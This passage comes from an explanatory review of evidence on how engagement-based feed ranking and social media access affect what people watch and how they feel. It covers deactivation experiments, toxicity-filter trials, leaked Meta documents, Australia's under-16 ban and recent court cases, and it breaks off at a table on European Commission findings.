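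Luo and colleagues argue that the system's estimates of users' interests became more accurate. A system that rarely shows someone celebrity videos has little data on whether they would like them, so it can underestimate their interest indefinitely. In their model, the system combines its old estimate with new evidence, but changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves far enough to justify an update. Suppose that a user's true interest is 0.6, the system's estimate is 0.2, and the estimate must move by more than 0.1 to change the recommendations. If ordinary use gives the new evidence a weight of 10%, the estimate moves by 0.04 and the recommendations stay the same. If the campaign raises the weight to 50%, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the system starts recommending more of what the user likes.

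This explanation assumes that the user's interest was 0.6 all along. If the campaign had instead raised it from 0.2 to 0.6, the user would have watched more celebrity videos and the feed would have changed in much the same way.

Luo and colleagues split viewing into what the platform recommended and how much of it people watched, to separate the system's behaviour from the users'. People became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. The researchers found no significant relationship between the size of this increase and how related a category was to the celebrities, whereas a new taste created by the celebrities should have produced the largest increase in related categories. They conclude that the system had become better at choosing individual videos within each category. They say they cannot fully rule out that people had become more attached to the platform in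 general, but note that people did not watch more of its live streams, which the feed's ranking does not control.

Habit is a harder explanation to rule out. Luo and colleagues argue that it would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, not change the mix of videos in their feeds. But someone could get used to staying up late during the campaign while the recommender adjusted to their interest in gaming videos. In the seventh and eighth weeks, night-time use was still higher, but there was no detectable increase in total use. A habit of watching later at night could produce this pattern, although total use may have risen by too little to detect.

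The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference in night-time use between the groups, they increased it by 93% among people who received one because of the boost. The researchers call the effects unusually large, especially for one clip of under thirty seconds. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night-time use fell slightly, as the platform had intended, but that result was only marginally significant.

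### How to tell matching, habit and taste apart

Recommendations can also change choices by informing people. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment with over 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. The researchers randomly divided the 750 films the system rated highest for each user into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group, the researchers only asked users what they expected of films in the second, and they left the third alone. Users watched 1.2% of the films left alone, about 1.4% of those they were only asked about, and about 3% of those the site could recommend. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. Watching a film also changed what they expected of similar ones.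 So someone who watches one Korean thriller and then several more may have learned about a taste they already had.

Better matching, habit and changed taste predict different results in tests run after the difference in recommendations has ended:

| Test after the experiment | Better matching | Habit | Changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups get identical recommendations in the same app | No difference | Differences in when and how much people watch, or in which series they continue | Differences in the kinds of items people choose |
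| Both groups try and rate the same unfamiliar items outside the app | No difference | Little or no difference | Different ratings |

People should try items before rating them, so that their ratings do not just reflect expectations. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), a public collection of users' expectations of films they have not seen, could also help researchers account for expectations.

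A platform that keeps learning will not give users identical recommendations unless the company deliberately arranges it. In the bedtime campaign, the company could have deleted the campaign week's data from half of the boosted users' profiles. If these users had still watched more at night than the control group, the users themselves would have changed. If only the boosted users whose data was left in place had watched more, the system's learning would have been responsible.

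None of these experiments separated all three explanations. Spotify's follow-up comes closest to the test inside the app, and its results favour matching, at least after two weeks of exposure. Zielnicki and colleagues let users' preferences depend on their viewing history, but did not try to determine whether earlier viewing causes later choices or only reveals an existing taste.

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo's *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), a much smaller study, comes closest to measuring taste outside an app. They recruited 110 people from southern Europe who knew little electronic music and analysed data from 94. Each weekday for four weeks, participants listened to a three-minute mix of either many electronic genres or only trance. The researchers linked to the full tracks on YouTube so that playing them would not influence participants' Spotify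 recommendations.

Four weeks after the last session, 86% of the group with varied music were open to listening to at least an hour of electronic music a week, up from 73% at the start, a change of about six people. In the trance group, the share rose from 76% to 82%, or about three people. In a reaction-time test, both positive and negative associations with the genre drifted towards neutral, so the test did not show growing affection for it. The group with varied music disliked more of the sessions but explored the full tracks more often, which looks more like curiosity than a new taste. Every group heard electronic music, so the rise in openness could also reflect repeated questioning or a wish to please the researchers.

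## Experiments on wellbeing

Changes in what people watch, or even in what they like, do not show whether they are better or worse off. In most experiments on wellbeing, researchers took away people's access to a platform, which removes much more than the ranked feed. In fewer experiments, they changed only the feed. Critics of algorithms often cite the harm from platform access as if ranking caused all of it.

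### Paying people to leave

In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. These users became less politically polarised, and their subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020).

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a far larger scale before the 2020 presidential election, as part of the same collaboration with Meta that tested chronological feeds. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were paid $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest were paid $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so the groups differed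 by five weeks of use. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook, enough to move someone from the median to about the 52nd percentile. For people who left Instagram, it improved by 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had registered. Across both platforms and all three questions, the average change was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations in a review the researchers cite.

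Some groups may have gained more than others. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111σ among women aged 18 to 24, and leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are tentative and need testing in further trials.

More than a quarter of participants let the team track their phones. Among them, leaving Facebook cut use of it by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, and leaving Instagram hardly changed the total. People used TikTok, YouTube, Twitter, Snapchat and web browsers instead. The experiment therefore compared using Facebook with using slightly more of several other apps, most of which also rank by engagement. If engagement ranking does similar harm on all of them, most of that harm would not show up in the result.

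Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who did may differ from other users in ways that weighting cannot correct. But correlational methods are worse than experiments. When Allcott and colleagues applied the correlational methods of hundreds of earlier papers to their own data, the estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

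### Facebook before it had a feed

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) studied people gaining access to Facebook instead of losing it. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. The researchers compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not. This difference-in-differences comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between colleges and of nationwide trends. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and more students reported that poor mental health had damaged their academic work. The researchers suggest that Facebook harmed students by prompting them to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

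As Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed at the time. Students looked up one another's profiles, and no algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, so a harm about as large as the later gains from quitting arose without engagement ranking. Ranking may therefore not be the cause of the harm found in experiments on access, though it could still do harm today by making unfavourable comparisons more frequent.

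The campus study also bears on a common objection to the quitting experiments, which is that they measure the wrong thing. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives three reasons why small gains from quitting are compatible with large harm from social media:

- People who quit have often used social media for years. A teenager who has learned to compare herself constantly with others may go on doing so after three weeks away.
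- Most trials last between one and three weeks, while the worry is about years of use.
- In a trial, one person quits and almost everyone around them carries on. Friends still make plans online, share posts with people who have no account and pass on their moods, while schools and clubs still expect everyone to be reachable there.

The campus rollout avoids most of the first and third problems, because students were joining Facebook rather than quitting, and whole colleges joined at the same time. Yet its estimate is close to that of the 2018 experiment, in which individuals quit. This is only weak evidence against the idea that group effects multiply the harm many times over, because Facebook in 2005 was a much smaller part of students' lives than today's apps are of teenagers' lives.

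### Why people stay

If leaving social media makes people slightly happier, poor self-control may explain why they need to be paid to do it. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song temporarily paid people to use social media less. Participants still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Use also fell substantially when people could set limits on their own future screen time, which people with perfect self-control would not need. Using a model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

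In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, nobody ends up worse off on average, because people foresee how long they will stay. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so this guarantee no longer holds. However, the 31% is a share of use, not of harm, and it covers everything that keeps people on their phones, including notifications and messages as well as ranking.

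A second explanation is that people use an app because others do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram. Students wanted payment to leave on their own, but on average they would pay to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Suppose a student would lose $50 worth of enjoyment by leaving on her own, because her friends would carry on without her, but would gain $20 worth if everyone left. She keeps using the app even though she would prefer it not to exist.

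The result complicates the case for leaving the platforms alone. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Makarin and Mandile (2025) conclude from causal research that social media harms mental health, but they advise regulators to be cautious because people get large benefits from it that addiction only partly explains. Economists usually measure such benefits by asking how much people would need to be paid to stop. The student in the example would ask for $50, which would be counted as a benefit of the app even though it is compensation for being left out. Makarin and Mandile's favoured remedies include helping parents to coordinate restrictions, for instance through phone bans in schools, so that children who stop using an app are not left out.

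### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents shortly before or around the start of the ban and again about three months later. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the results.

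| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who said those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing did not change. Most (65.4%) said the law had not affected them, 19.9% described a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Some children felt cut off from group chats, while others were relieved that fewer friends were on social media.

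Most of the children who were supposed to leave social media did not, so these results don't show that it is harmless. The share using a platform with or without an account fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The main reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1σ, a fall of 10 percentage points in account ownership would raise the average by 0.01σ, but a survey of 803 children can reliably detect only changes of roughly 0.1σ or more. There was also no comparison group, and the earlier survey took place around the end of the school year, when moods may differ anyway.

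Two academic surveys also found that most teenagers had kept their access. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that over 85% of under-16s in one survey, published in the *British Medical Journal*, still used restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes the other, which compared 136 teenagers in July 2026 with a group from 2024. Of the 136, 105 had kept or created an account, and daily use was similar in the two groups. Going by these reports, neither survey measured wellbeing.

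The changes in what children believe about their peers may be the more important result. In a collective trap, people stay partly because they expect to miss out if they leave, and fewer children now expect that. The regulator cautions that this shift may come from public discussion of the ban and is unlikely to change behaviour unless platforms enforce the age limit. It plans further surveys up to two years after the start. Even a well-enforced ban would test access to accounts, so it could not isolate the effect of ranking.

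### Changing the feed and keeping the app

The most direct evidence that ranking harms wellbeing comes from Instagram, which introduced an algorithmic feed in 2016. *The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) used a long-running Dutch survey to follow the same people before and after the change, comparing Instagram users with people who had accounts on other platforms but not on Instagram. The new feed worsened teenagers' mental health, and Mandile found that a greater willingness to report problems did not explain the result. Further evidence suggested that the algorithm favoured posts that prompt unfavourable comparisons, the mechanism Braghieri and colleagues proposed for early Facebook.

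These teenagers were not randomly assigned to Instagram, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Anything else that affected only Instagram users at about that time would look like an effect of ranking. One candidate is Stories, a format for posts that disappear after a day, which Instagram launched in August 2016.

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) describes a test of personalisation on TikTok. For one week, 88 users kept their normal feed, and for a second week they had one less closely matched to their interests. They filled in daily surveys and sent screenshots of their usage figures. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and had more control over their use, but enjoyed it less.

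There was no control group, and everyone had the two feeds in the same order. People who report their TikTok use every day may start to cut down regardless of the feed, and a busy second week would also reduce use. If half the participants had started with the less personalised feed, the researchers could have separated these influences from the effect of the feed. Still, if personalisation only exploited impulses, people should have enjoyed TikTok at least as much without it. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the personalised feed seems to be both more "moreish" and more enjoyable per video. However, enjoyment over a week is a different outcome from depression or life satisfaction.

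Personalisation can also go wrong by confusing related topics. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* (Solheim and Wang, 2026) reports from an earlier field experiment that algorithms recommended more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies. Presumably many people watch both kinds of video, so a system that predicts engagement treats them as similar, although their messages are nearly opposite.

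The field experiment established what the algorithms recommended, and Solheim and Wang designed a laboratory study to find out whether those recommendations harm people. They planned to recruit at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 and ask how much they would pay to exclude certain topics. The women would then spend ten minutes with a simulated feed containing body-positive videos, weight-loss videos, a mixture or neither, and answer questions about their mood and body image. The design also tests whether people can skip videos they have said they want to avoid. If they watch them anyway, watch time is a poor guide to their wishes. A ten-minute feed cannot show the effects of months of such videos, and the researchers calculated that they could detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more between the single-topic feeds and the neutral one.

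Two larger randomised trials changed people's feeds on real platforms and found no significant effect on wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues ran one on X, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran the other.

### Hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

Ranking by engagement can favour angry posts, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that people felt worse when they saw fewer of them. They recruited American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer, once during the 2024 election campaign and again in summer 2025, and asked them to install a browser extension. For 60% of participants, the extension hid toxic posts and comments, and for half of that group it also hid some posts that treated opponents as outsiders or less than human. To identify toxic text, the extension used Perspective, software from Google's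 Jigsaw unit that estimates what share of readers would call a text rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. It hid anything for which the estimated share was at least about a third.

The remaining 40% formed two control groups. The extension hid nothing for one group and hid a similar amount of content at random for the other. The random group controls for the possibility that hiding posts upsets people whatever the posts contain.

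The filter removed almost all toxic items on the computers that ran it. Such items made up 0.05% of what the treated group saw, compared with 7.75% for the control groups. Participants completed standard screening questionnaires for anxiety and depression before the study and six weeks later. The researchers analysed the answers of the 664 people who had used the extension and finished the second survey.

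| Outcome after six weeks | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Symptoms of anxiety and depression combined | +0.15σ |
| Anxiety | +0.13σ, or 0.7 points out of 21 |
| Depression | +0.16σ, or 1.0 points out of 27 |
| People with at least moderate symptoms of either | +12.1 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34σ |
| Anger and fear of missing out | No significant change |

Hiding random content had no significant effect (−0.08σ, standard error 0.08σ). Compared with random hiding alone, the toxicity filter had an effect of 0.20σ. In a further survey at twelve weeks, with the filter still running, symptoms remained 0.13σ higher, although fewer people answered and the estimate is less precise. Treated participants were no more likely than others to say their experience of social media had changed, so they probably didn't guess what the extension was doing.

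The researchers suggest that toxic posts also carry social information. An angry post from a friend shows readers what people in their circle care about and that others are present and reacting. In the researchers' account, losing this information leaves readers feeling more alone, even though the feed is more pleasant. Several patterns fit this account. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal acquaintances and fewer from public figures and organisations. It was 0.17σ for Facebook and 0.21σ for X but only 0.01σ for Reddit, where people gather around topics more than around friends. It also appeared among Democrats and Republicans but hardly at all among independents. Among toxic political posts with a clear leaning, those that favoured the reader's own side outnumbered the rest by about three or four to one, so the filter mostly removed posts from that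 side. The researchers also considered whether people think better of themselves when they see others behave badly. The filter did lower participants' views of themselves relative to others, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than that for the main effect. The team added the loneliness questions late, so only participants in the second round answered them at the start and again after six weeks. The 0.34σ estimate comes from two responses each from 171 people, and including the first round's twelve-week answers reduces it to 0.21σ. The differences between platforms and types of user are correlations, because the experiment didn't assign people to have more friends in their feeds. A trial that hid toxic posts by friends for one group and toxic posts by public figures for another would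 test the explanation directly.

### How far to trust the result

The main finding is better supported than many surprising results because the researchers registered the outcome in advance, the two rounds of the study agree, and a difference this large would occur only about 0.3% of the time if there were no real effect. But the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05σ to 0.25σ, and small trials with statistically significant results tend to overestimate the effect. The rise in the number of people with moderate symptoms also looks too large. Before the study, 31% of participants were above the cutoff. If symptoms followed a bell curve and everyone got worse by 0.15σ, about 5 more people in 100 would cross it, but the study found 12. Either people near the cutoff reacted more strongly than others or chance inflated the figure.

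The estimate that losing toxic posts makes people feel 0.15σ worse is also hard to reconcile with the effect of quitting. People who leave Facebook stop seeing its toxic posts too, yet on average they feel 0.06σ better. If the effects simply add up, losing everything else on Facebook would have to make them feel 0.21σ better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning and suggest that the gains from avoiding unfavourable comparisons could be that large. Smaller gains might be enough, because people who quit one platform find toxic posts and social contact on others. But a true effect nearer the bottom of the confidence interval would fit the other evidence more easily.

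The sample also limits the conclusions. The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although being in the treated group did not affect who dropped out. Participants were 41 years old on average, two thirds came from an online survey panel, and all used social media largely on a computer. The result may therefore not apply to teenagers on phones, the group that parents and regulators worry about most.

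The larger trials that found no effect on wellbeing made gentler changes to feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's toxicity ranker only moved insults down the feed, where readers could still find them by scrolling. Three of the four researchers behind the toxicity filter also worked on the Challenge, so different research habits probably do not explain the disagreement. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing when they switched people to X's ranked feed. This counts slightly against the explanation based on social connection, because posts from strangers displaced some posts from accounts those people had chosen to follow, which should have made them feel less connected. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, moving hostile posts far down the feed temporarily reduced anger and sadness. These results do not contradict each other, because a reader could easily feel calmer while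 scrolling and lonelier over the following weeks.

Moderation also affects the people whom toxic posts attack, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did not study them. They stress that their findings are not an argument for abandoning moderation. They suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that users can click through, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of public figures.

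Audits of Twitter and X found that their engagement-ranked feeds showed more angry or toxic posts than chronological ones. If such posts make readers feel connected, showing more of them may slightly protect readers' mental health, even while it worsens their view of political opponents.

### How much of the harm comes from ranking?

Experiments on adults have not shown that engagement ranking causes any of the harm from access to social media, but they also have not ruled out that ranking causes most of that harm. Leaving Facebook or Instagram improves wellbeing by roughly 0.04σ to 0.09σ. The effect of ranking alone is likely to be smaller, unless the apps people moved to also harmed them and hid part of the benefit of leaving. Few trials of ranking could detect such a small effect. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate of how ranking changed political opinions had a margin of error of about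 0.08σ either way. If their estimates for wellbeing were similarly imprecise, they could have missed an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook. For teenagers, Mandile's study suggests that ranking causes real harm, but it is a single study without random assignment.

Facebook's early years show that social comparison alone can cause harm, and a ranked feed could increase comparison by choosing the most admired photographs. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need to reduce posts that invite comparison, as others have reduced hostile ones. So far, most trials that changed particular kinds of post have targeted political and toxic content, which may not be what makes people unhappy.

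To settle the question, a trial would have to measure the effects of access and ranking in the same sample, using the same questions. Researchers could randomly assign schools to three groups for a school year. Pupils in the first group would use their apps as usual, those in the second would use the same apps with unranked or unpersonalised feeds, and those in the third would give up the apps. Assigning whole schools would address Felton's objection about friends who keep using the apps, and changing every major app at once would prevent pupils from moving to another ranked feed. If giving up the apps improved wellbeing by 0.10σ and removing the ranking improved it by 0.04σ, ranking would account for 40% of the harm. A fourth group with ranked feeds and a daily time limit would show whether ranking harms pupils through the content it selects or by keeping them online longer.

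Even if researchers assigned pupils individually, such a trial would need about 9,800 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. Assigning whole schools would require more, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. If differences between schools account for 2% of the variation in wellbeing and 100 pupils take part at each school, the trial would need about 29,000 pupils, or 290 schools, per group. Measuring wellbeing beforehand would reduce this, perhaps by half. European Union law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, so researchers there could run a smaller trial without the companies' help, but only the platforms could keep tens of thousands of pupils from switching the ranking back on.

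## Surveys, company records and court evidence

The companies that could run such a trial have been running smaller ones on their users for years. Outsiders learn the results when a company publishes them, an employee leaks them or a lawsuit forces their disclosure. Whoever releases the documents chooses which ones, so even a record that is good evidence about one test may not represent the results of all the tests. Anyone can run a survey, but surveys rely on what people report about themselves.

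### What people say about ranked feeds

In a 2026 YouGov poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred the algorithm and 38% preferred chronological order. People who like ranked feeds may spend more time on them, or ranking may work better for people who have given it more data, but a single poll isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

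The split matters because a company that counts hours gives more weight to heavy users. If they were a fifth of the population but accounted for four fifths of the time spent, chronological order would lead by 20 points when each person counted equally. The two options would tie at about 40% when people were weighted by the hours they spent.

People's stated preferences also differ from their behaviour. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample of X users, only 24% had chosen the chronological feed, although switching was easy. Many people never change a default, and "algorithm" has become an unflattering word. In Milli and colleagues' study, Twitter users rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed, though not when the tweets were political. The poll is therefore better evidence that people distrust ranking than that they would enjoy a chronological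 feed more. Interviews about ideal news feeds can give a better idea of what people would want instead.

### Teenagers' use and their mental health

Researchers have long disagreed over surveys that ask teenagers how much they use social media and how they feel. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review for *Nature* that most studies find small associations or none, and that teenagers who are already struggling may use the platforms more.

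Part of the disagreement is about which activities and users to group together. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in thousands of defensible ways and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. This is a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004), so a teenager one standard deviation above average in use would be about 0.06 standard deviations below average in wellbeing. Eating potatoes had a nearly as negative association with wellbeing. In 2022 Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the data and objected that the earlier figure combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. For girls' use of social media alone, they found associations of roughly 0.11 to 0.24.

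Measurement error makes both figures uncertain. A 2021 meta-analysis by Douglas Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the media use people report and the use their devices record. If people's errors were random, a measured correlation of 0.06 would imply a true one of about 0.16 (0.06 divided by 0.38). But unhappy teenagers may be more likely to overestimate their use, which would make the measured correlation too large.

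Studies that follow the same children over time have not settled whether heavier social media use harms wellbeing or poorer wellbeing leads to heavier use. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms. Orben and Przybylski, whose 2019 estimate was small, reported with other colleagues in 2022 that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, including 11 to 13 for girls.

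The two camps now agree more about the figures than about how to interpret them. An average association can be small even if some girls are badly affected, and it can also arise entirely because unhappy teenagers seek company online. Allcott and colleagues tested correlational methods against their own experiment and found errors in unpredictable directions, which is a reason not to put much weight on either reading. Mandile's study of Instagram's switch to an algorithmic feed is more informative about the effect of ranking itself than any of these surveys.

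### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family, and said that people would probably spend less time on Facebook. The change replaced one set of engagement signals with another. According to internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a like earned one point, a reshare without text five and a substantial comment 30. In the earlier example, these weights on likes and comments would give the provocative claim a score of 0.92 and the pleasant photograph 0.25.

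Facebook's own researchers concluded that the change had side effects. They wrote that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread. One Polish party's team told them that negative posts had risen from about half of its posts to 80%. This is some of the only direct evidence for Clementson's argument that ranking changes what people write, but it is the party's own estimate, and its team had a reason to blame Facebook for the party's tone.

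The records on emoji reactions are better evidence because they describe what happened when staff changed a ranking weight. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had counted each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Staff reduced the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. So by then, at least one weight that had favoured provocative posts was not increasing engagement.

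Facebook responded to the leaks by saying that political division in the United States had been growing since long before social media. That is true, but it does not address the researchers' narrower claim about which posts the ranking rewarded. Many of the leaked memos came from staff whose job was to find problems and who were arguing for changes. The memos mostly concern the content of the feed, and none of this evidence shows how much the 2018 change altered anyone's opinions or mood.

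### When platforms add other signals

Several companies have tried ranking partly by what users say about posts. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict the answers and ranked posts lower if the predicted answer was "bad". *The New York Times* reported that this reduced objectionable content but also made people open Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version.

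Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that the company asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and predicts ratings for viewers it doesn't ask. Goodrow also reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

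The most systematic account is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues from industry and academia. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users on a platform, which is why companies do it. They also concluded that adding measures of quality, or answers to surveys about individual posts, can keep users even longer. But changes to ranking seldom affected wellbeing or polarisation enough for an ordinary product test to detect. People rarely used the controls for adjusting their feeds.

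A company can miss a benefit to retention if it stops a test too soon. Suppose a new ranking makes each user open the app 1% less often but lowers the share who quit each month from 2% to 1.9%. Total visits start out 1% lower, and the extra users take about ten months to close the gap. A company that tested the change for six weeks would reject it. Meta's data scientists described a real case in 2022, when sending people fewer notifications reduced visits at first but increased them in the long run. That case didn't involve feed ranking, but the same difficulty arises with any change that reduces visits before increasing them. According to Moehring and colleagues, companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, so these teams have little reason to wait. The group wants platforms to disclose how they judge the teams and the weights in the ranking formula.

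These accounts should carry less weight than the outside experiments because companies are most likely to publish results when serving users well also helped the business. YouTube's 0.5% is an example, whereas journalists revealed the Facebook test that reduced visits. The published cases show that the two goals sometimes coincide, but not how often.

### The study Meta stopped

In November 2025, court filings by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms revealed an internal Meta experiment called Project Mercury. Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Meta began the project in 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news consumption, wellbeing and daily social interactions. In 2020, its scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court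 Filings Allege* (2025) quotes internal documents stating that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

The filing alleges that Meta then stopped further work, said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results, and published nothing. One employee said the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta denies the allegations and says it stopped because the method was flawed, according to ThePrint. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", meaning that people's beliefs about Facebook influenced how they felt after leaving it, Fast Company reports.

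Stone's objection is serious. People know when they have quit Facebook, and someone who has read that it causes depression may expect to feel better and say so. But deactivation trials by outside researchers have the same weakness, and it is a reason to design a better study. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they expect and check whether only those who expected to feel better improve. They could also change the feed without telling people how, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did when they hid toxic posts.

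The disclosure adds less to the science than the headlines implied, because the quoted passages give the direction of the changes but not their size, a week is short, and quitting Facebook removes everything on it, not only the ranking. Allcott and colleagues' much larger study of the same year, since published, found changes in the same direction. Project Mercury matters more to the lawsuits, which partly concern what Meta knew and when. The plaintiffs' lawyers selected the quoted passages, which is a reason for caution in using them as either scientific or legal evidence.

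### What the Los Angeles jury decided

The first of these cases to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman, named in court as Kaley, who said that a social media addiction dating from childhood had damaged her mental health. In March 2026, after a five-week trial, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

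In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause, and jurors in a civil case need only find it more likely than not. The jurors were asked about one woman, whereas an experiment estimates an average over many people, so the two findings can differ and both be right. Suppose a platform worsens depression by a full standard deviation in 2% of its users and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is 0.02σ, too small for almost any trial to detect, yet a jury would be right to find for each person in that 2%. The jury may still have been wrong about Kaley, because nobody could observe how she would have fared without YouTube and Instagram.

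The verdict is even weaker evidence about ranking. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, American platforms are not legally responsible for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay, which they argued lead to longer and less intentional use. Even a plaintiff who believed that the selection of posts had caused the harm would have had good reason to argue about autoplay.

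ABC News notes that the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. Meta has since paid to settle other cases. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, which ended another trial and settled claims by 47 states. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in October it settled with a teenager partway through a further trial. Settlement sums reflect what a company thinks it might lose through a verdict, legal fees and bad publicity, so they don't measure how much harm its products did.

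### The European Commission against addictive design

European regulators do not have to prove that a particular user came to harm. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them (Article 35). In 2026 the European Commission reached three preliminary findings that concern recommender systems:

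| Date and platform | What the Commission objects to | Changes it wants |
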